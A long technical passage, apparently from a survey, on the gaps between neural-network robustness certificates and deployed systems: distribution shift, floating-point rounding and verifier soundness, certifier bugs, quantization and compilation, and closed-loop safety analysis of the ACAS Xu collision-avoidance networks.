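Let $A$ be the set of labelled inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust. Certified accuracy is then $P(A)$ on the test distribution and $Q(A)$ in deployment. The maximum covers every set, including $A$, so these two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance:

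$$Q(A) \ge P(A) - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q).$$

If certified accuracy is 70% and the distance is 0.2, at least 50% certified accuracy remains. The bound needs no information about the network. If the 70% was measured on 10,000 test images, the sampling error of about 1.2 points lowers the guarantee to 48.8%, with 95% confidence.

For example, suppose 10% of the road signs in a test set are stop signs, but 30% are in the town where the network runs. If the images of each kind of sign are otherwise the same, and the other kinds keep their relative proportions, the total variation distance is 0.2. In the worst case, the network's certified accuracy is 0% on stop signs and 77.8% on all other signs, which gives the overall 70% on the test set. Its certified accuracy in the town is then 54.4%. The general bound of 50% is lower because it also allows for shifts that replace only certified inputs with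 uncertified ones.

The bound is much less useful when the images themselves change. Suppose a new camera adds a one-pixel black border that no test image has. The total variation distance is then 1, so the bound allows certified accuracy to fall to zero, even though the border might barely affect the network. Such small differences between cameras are common.

### Certificates for shifted data

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to the inputs that turns one distribution into the other. A slight change to every image therefore produces a small Wasserstein distance, even if the total variation distance is 1.

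Their system adds random noise to each input and classifies the result once, without a vote. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound follows in three steps:

1. Pair each test input with a deployed input that has the same label, so that the average distance within pairs is at most $\epsilon$.
2. For a pair at distance $d$, the noisy versions of the two inputs have overlapping distributions. The chance of a correct answer can't differ between them by more than the total variation distance between these distributions, which is $\psi(d) = 2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$.
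3. Average over all pairs. The curve $\psi$ flattens as $d$ grows, so the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance.

The accuracy of the system therefore falls by at most

$$\psi(\epsilon) = 2\Phi\left( \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma} \right) - 1.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points, so a system with 70% accuracy keeps at least 50.3%. The bound holds for natural shifts and for attacks, even if an attacker leaves most images alone and makes larger changes to the vulnerable ones, as long as the average change stays within $\epsilon$. But it guarantees only the overall accuracy, not the prediction for any particular image.

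An $\ell_2$ distance of 0.25 is small in pixel terms, since raising every number in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step already moves the image by 0.22. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure shifts by the parameters of a transformation, as other certificates do with the angle of a rotation. For colour shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescale the image so that its highest value is 1. They apply the noise to the three exponents. The formula stays the same, but $\epsilon = 0.25$ now allows multiplying the red values of every image by 1.19 before rescaling.

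One CIFAR-10 system kept a certified accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. It picks one colour channel at random and ignores the other two. A colour shift only multiplies that channel by a constant, which the system removes by rescaling. Calculating a certificate for a whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples.

These guarantees cover only shifts that someone can describe in advance with a suitable distance. Kumar and colleagues leave changes in weather and facial expressions to future work. Their distance also requires each label to stay the same, so any change in class proportions makes it infinite. Their certificate therefore does not cover the road-sign example, which the total variation bound covers easily.

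### Certified models on corrupted images

Where no useful bound exists, researchers can still measure how classifiers perform. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested leading smoothed classifiers on corrupted images and found them vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions, such as changes in the weather, which affect broad areas of an image rather than fine detail. They consider these classifiers unfit for deployment in their current form.

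A certificate for a foggy image is still valid, but the prediction may be wrong, or the vote may be closer, which makes the certified radius smaller. Fog may have these effects because Gaussian noise hides fine detail during training, so the network learns to rely on the broad areas that fog changes. The study's preprint, *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), proposes a remedy called FourierMix, which adds altered images to the training data.

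Certified training can also help with corrupted images. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from their training, and measured how much of its ordinary accuracy each network kept. Networks with certified training generally kept more than an undefended network did, but the effect varied greatly with the type of corruption, and they failed when the brightness changed. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently do better on corrupted images, so an operator can't use that score to choose the network that will perform best when the data shift.

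A shift can also break a pattern that the network has learned to rely on. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, colour partly predicts the digit during training, but this relationship changes in the test data. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) reports that this change sharply reduced both the accuracy and the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers. Certificates on the training data do not reveal the reliance on colour. Changes within a small radius leave a digit's colour almost unchanged, so a network that uses only colour can have large certified radii.

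### Estimating the size of a shift

Both bounds above require a limit on the size of the shift, and a test set collected before deployment can't provide one. An operator can assume a limit, for instance by restricting the conditions in which the system runs, or take measurements during use.

Unlabelled images can be enough to show that deployed data differ from the test set by more than an assumed limit. The operator can train a second classifier to distinguish test images from deployed ones. If it is correct 75% of the time on a large new sample with equal numbers of both, the total variation distance is at least about $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$, so an assumed limit of 0.2 is wrong. If it can't distinguish them, the shift may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. Comparing the two collections image by image doesn't help either, because two sets of photographs usually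 have no image in common, even if they come from the same camera on the same day.

An operator can measure certified accuracy in deployment by drawing 1,000 deployed images at random, having people label them and running the certifier on each. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence that certified accuracy in deployment is no more than 3.9 percentage points below the measured value. This requires no assumption about how far the deployed data differ from the original test set, but the result applies only to the period in which the sampled images arrived. The operator has to repeat the measurement as conditions change, and between measurements the guarantee still depends on an assumed limit on how far the data have shifted.

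## When the running program differs from the verified network

Most of the proofs described so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, in which every sum and product is exact. A deployed network is a program that rounds the result of almost every operation, so its scores differ from those in the proof. The differences are tiny in an ordinary network, but someone who chooses the weights can make them large enough to reverse predictions.

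### Why the order of operations matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53 significant binary digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, uses 32 bits and keeps 24. If a result needs more digits, the computer rounds it to a nearby number that fits.

Between $2^{53}$ and $2^{54}$, double precision can represent only even numbers. The sum $2^{53} + 1$ lies halfway between two of them, and the default rule rounds it to $2^{53}$. As a result,

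$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

With exact arithmetic, both would equal 1. The result also depends on precision, since $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Each neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial sums. How the sum is divided varies between libraries and can change with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. Some convolution routines, such as Winograd's, rearrange the whole calculation to run faster. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *TAO* that thread scheduling can also change the result between two runs on the same processor. They compared four types of graphics processor and found that the errors in transformers were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than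 the theoretical worst case.

Small rounding errors can break a property that holds exactly in theory. In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

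A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network over real numbers. It is practically sound if they hold for the program in deployment. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the second problem by describing the environment $E$, which includes the hardware, the precision, the library and every order of operations that might occur. Let $R_E(x')$ be the set of score lists that the program can produce for input $x'$. The prediction $c$ is robust in practice if

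$$\text{for every storable } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ and every } z \in R_E(x'), \quad c \text{ has the highest score in } z.$$

Many verifiers account for rounding, but only in their own calculations. Interval methods, for example, can round each lower bound down and each upper bound up so that the range always contains the exact result. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't extend its proof to the running program, because the proof would still describe the network computed without rounding.

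A sum of four numbers is enough to show the problem:

$$1 + 1 + 2^{53} - 2^{53}$$

Adding the numbers from left to right requires no rounding, so interval arithmetic returns the single value 2. A program that starts with $2^{53}$ and then adds the ones loses both to rounding and returns 0, which the interval doesn't contain. If the verifier adds the numbers in the program's order, it gets the interval $[0, 4]$, which contains both results.

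Szász and colleagues prove general versions of both observations. If a verifier follows the order that produces the lowest possible output, its lower bound is valid for every order, and the same is true of the highest output and the upper bound. Interval arithmetic is therefore practically sound when the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding. If the program may use any order, there are always inputs and an order that produce an output outside the interval. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness because they reduce to interval arithmetic on a plain sum of constants.

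There is also no simple way to find the order of addition that gives the lowest result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

### Inputs at the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020) carried out the first systematic attack on verified networks through rounding, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained the networks without tampering and changed only the inputs. They targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that calculates the lowest margin in the perturbation set as exactly as its own arithmetic allows and so leaves almost no slack.

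Jia and Rinard tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of convolution in PyTorch. They dimmed each image until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove it robust. Some permitted change to the image then brought the correct class's lead over the next class almost to zero, and further random adjustments of about $10^{-7}$ were often enough for rounding to change the prediction. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd implementation, which has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these.

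CROWN was much less vulnerable because its bounds are looser. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard made it fail only when they also chose the network's weights and architecture.

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not solve the problem in general. They reason that the necessary margin depends on the network, and that a malicious supplier can design a network that needs a large one.

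### Networks that change with the machine

Szász and colleagues showed that a malicious supplier could make a network misclassify inputs only in a chosen computing environment. They started with an MNIST network trained for robustness and added neurons whose exact output is constant but whose computed output depends on the precision or the order of additions. Any such calculation can be used to switch the network's behavior. In the targeted environment, the added neurons change the predictions to wrong classes. Elsewhere the network behaves normally, so tests on a different machine may not detect the change.

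One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another did the reverse. Three more depended on the order of additions, and the table shows the accuracy of the one that switched most often:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
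| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing only the batch size was enough to switch the network's behaviour.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would certify none of them, because the predictions are wrong in some possible environment. All ten configurations failed on the network that depended on precision and on one of the three that depended on order. All ten passed on the network in the table, whose wrong output happens to lie within the usual interval bounds. Four passed on the remaining order-dependent network, and Szász and colleagues attribute those passes to luck.

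The precision failure is the more serious of the two. Nine of the configurations worked in 64-bit arithmetic, while deployed networks commonly use 32 bits. The order-dependent network that every verifier got wrong behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried, so the order the verifiers missed is possible but had not been observed. The attack also requires a supplier who knows something about the machine that will run the network.

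### Whether slack protects ordinary networks

Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant usually leave much more slack than a complete verifier does. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this slack is enough to absorb rounding. The networks ran in single precision and the certifier calculated with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

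The first search looked for false certificates at any radius and found them for all three networks, which classified MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The radii were about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Slack therefore doesn't make these certificates sound, although changes this small don't matter in practice. In half precision, a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009.

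The second search used ordinary test images and the standard $\ell_2$ radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. For each certified image, a projected gradient attack searched within the radius for another 8-bit image that the program classified differently. It found none for any of the three networks. This doesn't prove that none exist, but they should be rare, because the rounding errors can refute a certificate only if they exceed the image's spare margin plus the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overstates the true change.

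Murray then altered the networks so that large numbers appear during the calculation and almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic. The exact scores hardly change and the Lipschitz constants don't change at all, but the rounding errors become about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that received a different prediction. The search refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. It can miss counterexamples, so more of the certificates may be false.

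A certifier that models the network only in exact real arithmetic can't detect this manipulation, because the altered network is nearly identical to the original in that arithmetic.

### Adding a bound on rounding

Rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the running program has no Lipschitz constant, and increasing the exact network's constant wouldn't solve the problem. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and bounds the rounding errors separately.

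Let $m$ be the exact margin over a rival class, $\hat m$ the margin that the program computes, and $L$ a Lipschitz constant for $m$. For any input $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the argument has three steps:

1. The computed margin at $x'$ is at least $m(x') - E_{\text{ball}}$, where $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error everywhere within the radius.
2. The exact margin $m(x')$ is at least $m(x) - L\epsilon$.
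3. The exact margin $m(x)$ is at least $\hat m(x) - E_{\text{centre}}$, where $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error at $x$.

The prediction is therefore safe if, for every rival class,

$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

The certifier calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a layer have a total length of at most $r$ and an error of at most $D$. For a layer without added constants, the error of the values leaving it is at most about

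$$\|W\|_2 \, D + n u \, \big\| |W| \big\|_2 \, r.$$

The first term is the earlier error, which the weights $W$ can multiply by at most their spectral norm. The second is new rounding error, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron and $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation ($2^{-24}$ in single precision). The bound uses $|W|$, the matrix of absolute values of the weights, because rounding errors need not cancel. It holds for any order of additions. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

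A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so $nu$ in the first layer is about 0.00018 in single precision. In half precision, where $u = 2^{-11}$, $nu$ is 1.5 and the bound is useless. None of the networks received any certificates in half precision.

The table shows certified accuracy in single precision. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision and used the measured errors and sizes of internal values to tighten the bounds. An operator can do this before deployment.

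| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | With worst-case rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

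The worst-case bound on rounding error removes little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The rounding bound grows with the size of the numbers in the input and the rest of the required margin grows with the certified radius, so rounding matters more when the input is large relative to the radius. The $\ell_2$ norm of a typical CIFAR-10 image is 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network.

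The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and at the standard radii it certified no image for any of the altered networks. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The single-precision mode of ERAN, an existing tool that also accounts for rounding, reached 90.46% certified accuracy on MNIST but at most 0.02% on the other four image datasets, even though it covered a smaller perturbation set.

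Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a proof of correctness. The theory also assumes that every operation rounds in the standard way. TensorFlow, a common library, replaces extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with a simpler program that rounds each operation individually. Murray leaves merged operations and specialised routines for graphics processors for future work. The certificates therefore apply to a plain implementation of a network with ordinary dense layers, while many deployments use faster code.

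### Errors in the certifier

A correct theorem doesn't help if the program that applies it has a bug. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three errors in a certifier by Leino and colleagues.

The most damaging flaw affected the Lipschitz constant. The certifier estimated each layer's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weights and scaling it back to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added a small number to the vector's length, which made the estimate too low for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of an ordinary MNIST network without changing its function. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified, out of 10,000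 in the test set.

Another bug made the certifier approve, at every radius, any output with equal scores for all classes, although an input that produces such an output lies exactly on a class boundary. The third error occurred in networks with extremely small weights, where the computed Lipschitz constant could round to zero, so every prediction received a certificate.

Even without these errors, the method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small for a valid certificate. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches from above. Starting with $A_0 = W$, it computes $A_{k+1} = A_k^\top A_k$, which squares the spectral norm at each step. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. Therefore

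$$\|W\|_2 \le \|A_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

The first layer of the two-neuron network in earlier examples has a true norm of $\sqrt 2$, about 1.4142. The bound starts at 2, falls to 1.68 after one step and 1.54 after two, and reaches 1.4143 after twelve.

The new certifier uses exact fractions. The researchers wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against its specification. On the same MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, almost the same as the original program's 95.76%. But exact arithmetic made it slow, and calculating the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Murray later reduced this to about 20 seconds by using double precision and tracking the rounding errors. The Dafny proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, and Murray refuted certificates that this certifier had issued.

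### Verifying the code and checking counterexamples

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. General software verifiers can analyze C code with its actual rounding and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per task, the tools gave the right answer on 11% of tasks on average, a wrong answer on 3% and no answer on the rest.

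CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 without an error. The average share of correct answers fell from 42% on single layers to 3% on small control networks, so these tools can't yet replace the network verifiers described earlier.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but the result of the check still depends on the program that runs it. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers therefore tested every counterexample in one fixed software environment.

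Manino and colleagues translated networks from an earlier competition into C and found that some counterexamples stopped working. Verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 of the properties, but for two of these, none worked in the C version. The two properties might still be false there, since other counterexamples could exist.

The fixed environment makes scoring consistent, but proofs and counterexamples still rely on different arithmetic. Verifiers are supposed to reason about the network over real numbers, while counterexamples are checked with a floating-point program. A tool could therefore correctly prove a property of the exact network, and the competition could still accept a counterexample to it.

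### Quantization and compilation

Before deployment, engineers often quantize a network, which means storing its weights and internal values with fewer bits. The quantized network is a different function, so a certificate for the original doesn't automatically apply to it. A guarantee may still hold if the original margin is large enough. The 1-Lipschitz network from an earlier example has a margin of 0.34 and a certified radius of 0.24. If quantization changes each score by at most 0.05, the margin falls by at most 0.1, to no less than 0.24, so a radius of $0.24/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.17, remains certified. The limit of 0.05 must hold throughout the perturbation set, so measuring the change on test images isn't enough.

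Quantization can also remove the rounding problem, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as the sum fits in the format. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same effect in floating point. If all internal values are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the computed sum is off by less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding it to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. With $s_0 = s_1 = 1/16$, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so the method removes any error below 1/512, or about 0.002.

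The program and the verifier then work with the same function, but the results on binary-weight traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP 2026 suggest that proofs don't necessarily become easier.

Compilers such as TensorRT and TorchInductor change the arithmetic less visibly. They rewrite a network to run faster on particular hardware, partly by merging and reordering operations. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this changes a prediction. For each chosen input, they ran the original and compiled networks on random nearby inputs. They stopped when the evidence showed that the predictions differed on at most 0.1% of such inputs, when it showed that the rate was clearly higher, or when they reached a limit on the number of draws.

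Of 840 checks across 21 tasks, 817 ended in acceptance, 4 ended in rejection and 19 were inconclusive. Compilation therefore rarely matters for random changes. Because the checks rely on random trials, acceptance doesn't rule out a rare input that an attacker could search for. A certificate for the original network covers the compiled one only if the proof also bounds the difference in their arithmetic.

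### When rounding matters

If an operator trains a network honestly and runs it in single precision, rounding is a minor concern compared with the other gaps in a certificate. To refute certificates, Jia and Rinard needed specially dimmed images and a verifier with almost no slack. Murray couldn't refute any certificate for an ordinary test image at standard radii. If rounding does make such a certificate false, the practical effect is probably like overstating the radius by about a millionth. Half precision allows much larger errors, and neither tool Murray compared could certify anything in that format.

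Randomized smoothing avoids part of the problem because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including a program that rounds. But the noise is rounded too, so it is only approximately Gaussian. The program must also behave the same way during certification and use. An operator who certifies with large batches and answers queries with small ones could miss the kind of switch that Szász and colleagues built.

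Rounding matters much more when the weights come from an untrusted supplier, such as the anonymous publisher of a downloaded model. Testing the network with the deployment hardware, library, precision and batch size would expose a switch that is active there, because accuracy would collapse. It would miss the networks that Murray altered, whose accuracy barely changed, but an operator could detect those with a certifier that includes a rounding bound. On the altered MNIST network, including this bound reduces the number of test images certified at radius 0.3 from 9,549 to zero, while an honestly trained network loses only a few.

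## The network inside a larger system

A certificate covers one output at a time, but many systems act on a long series of outputs, and each action changes the next input. A proof about each output therefore may not show that the whole system is safe. Researchers have studied this problem closely in aircraft collision avoidance.

### Proofs about single decisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (1.5 or 3 degrees per second). Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network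 has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. That network gives each advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks:

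| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held for all |
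| Advisories are consistent within a stated region (six properties) | 1 each | Four held, one failed, one had no answer |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The single failure in the last row was a real error, which simulations had also revealed. The developers planned to retrain that network.

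Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for all $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 0.1. At the other two, it was stable up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05.

Some of these proofs were slow, and proving one property of a single network took 50 hours. The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties. Three tools solved all 186 instances of this benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, according to Ladner and colleagues. However, none of the ten properties covers whether the aircraft will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

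### Why correct decisions can end in a collision

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. A verifier proves that the car's network always brakes when an obstacle is within 40 metres. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so if it starts braking at 40 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. The network satisfies the property, but the property doesn't account for how the car moves.

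Decisions can also cancel each other out. A collision avoidance system that alternated between weak left and weak right turns would never issue "clear of conflict", so it would satisfy the property for intruders directly ahead. But the aircraft would stay within 1.5 degrees of its original heading.

To prove safety over time, a verifier has to analyse the network together with the motion it controls. This is called closed-loop verification. If $s_t$ is the state of both aircraft after $t$ seconds, $N$ is the network and $g$ describes the motion during the next second, then

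$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, N(s_t)).$$

Forward reachability starts with the set $R_0$ of all permitted starting states and computes each following set:

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, g(s, N(s)) : s \in R_t \,\}.$$

The system is safe if no $R_t$ contains a collision. As with bounds on a network's layers, the computed set is usually larger than the true one, and the excess carries over to the next step. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be more than 130 times its true width after 100 steps. When a set includes states with different advisories, the verifier must also follow each advisory separately. It may then report collisions that can't happen.

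### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided these problems in two ways. They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. Each network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so the analysis can run it on each one instead of bounding its layers. They also worked backwards:

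1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. For each cell and advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the motion is linear while the advisory stays the same.
3. Run the networks on the grid points that cover these earlier states, and discard the states where the networks would have given a different advisory.
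4. Repeat with the remaining states. If none remain, nothing leads to this collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and that the sensors are perfect. Better sensors or faster pilots can't fix a failure that occurs under these favourable conditions.

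With 1.27 million cells covering the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the ownship was slow and the intruder fast. The system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but too late to avoid a collision, as in the car example. In another, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

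The second case also shows a weakness in a common safety measure, which compares the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can reduce the total while causing some collisions that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Random simulation rarely finds these cases. On average, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were approaching each other's altitude. In 150 million simulations of the approaching case, the fastest ownship in a collision flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.1. The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, so these figures don't estimate how often collisions would happen in real traffic.

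Restricting the ownship's speed made a proof possible:

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | Collisions with the original networks |
| 950 to 1,000 | Collision with the original networks at 964.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | Proof of safety for the system with rounding, in 32 minutes |

This proof doesn't cover the original networks, so an operator would have to deploy the rounding as well. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, together cover 2,400 feet between checks. The collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. These networks also compress an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about the system that regulators would certify.

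Training can make closed-loop proofs easier, much as interval training does for classifiers. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues passed whole sets of altered inputs through a controller during training and penalised large sets of outputs. Verifiers could then prove properties for input changes up to nine times larger than with standard training.

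### Assumptions that papers rarely state

Bak and Tran list their assumptions, including perfect sensors. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined how common this is in research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and safety checks during operation, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They express the role of an assumption $A$ as

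$$(\text{model} \models \hat{G}) \wedge A \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{real system} \models G).$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the property proved for the model, $G$ is the corresponding property of the real system, and $\models$ means "satisfies". If $A$ is false, the proof gives no information about the real system, which may still be safe.

They gave each assumption one or more labels. The table groups the labels into their four categories and adds an example of each from collision avoidance:

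| Category | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations describe the aircraft's motion accurately |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The intruder flies straight |
| Physical | 18.7% | The aircraft can turn at 3 degrees per second |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Errors in measured distance stay below a limit |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, accounting for 27% of guarantee labels. Safety often depends on detecting an obstacle in time, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers rely on accurate sensing without saying so. Papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when a network was part of the system. Those that did usually described properties from training, such as a bound on the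 Lipschitz constant.

These shares measure how often authors state each assumption, and a rarely stated assumption may still be true. Li and colleagues also chose papers for variety rather than at random, and they left out research on security and on interaction with people, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. Still, a reader who wants to apply a guarantee can't check an assumption that was never stated. Li and colleagues recommend that authors describe and test the limits of sensing and perception, and state which starting conditions a safety guarantee requires.

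### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract makes such conditions explicit for each component. It states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return. The contracts fit together if each component's guarantee is at least as strong as the assumption of the next one. For collision avoidance, part of the chain could look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
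|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The intruder broadcasts its position | No network input is off by more than 0.025 |
| Network | No input is off by more than 0.025 | The advisory is the same as for exact inputs |
| Aircraft | An advisory arrives every second | The aircraft turns at the commanded rate |

The robustness tests by Katz and colleagues show how such a chain can fail. At two of the five inputs they tested, the network satisfies its contract for errors up to 0.025 but not for errors up to 0.05. If the sensors guarantee only that errors stay within 0.05, both components can work as specified and the system can still issue the wrong advisory.

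No useful network can satisfy this contract in every situation. The advisory has to change somewhere, for example when an intruder comes close enough to require a turn, and near that point even a tiny error can change it. There, the designer needs to guarantee instead that the aircraft stays safe whichever of the two advisories it receives. Only a closed-loop analysis can establish this, because the aircraft's safety depends on what happens after the advisory.

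Contracts must also cover missing measurements. Li and colleagues give the example of a safety proof that allows at most $k$ missing measurements in any $m$ consecutive ones. With $k = 2$ and $m = 10$, the controller never goes without data for more than two steps in a row. A 20% limit on average loss permits the same overall rate, but it would also allow the sensor to fail for a full minute if it worked well for long enough before and after.

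### Operating limits

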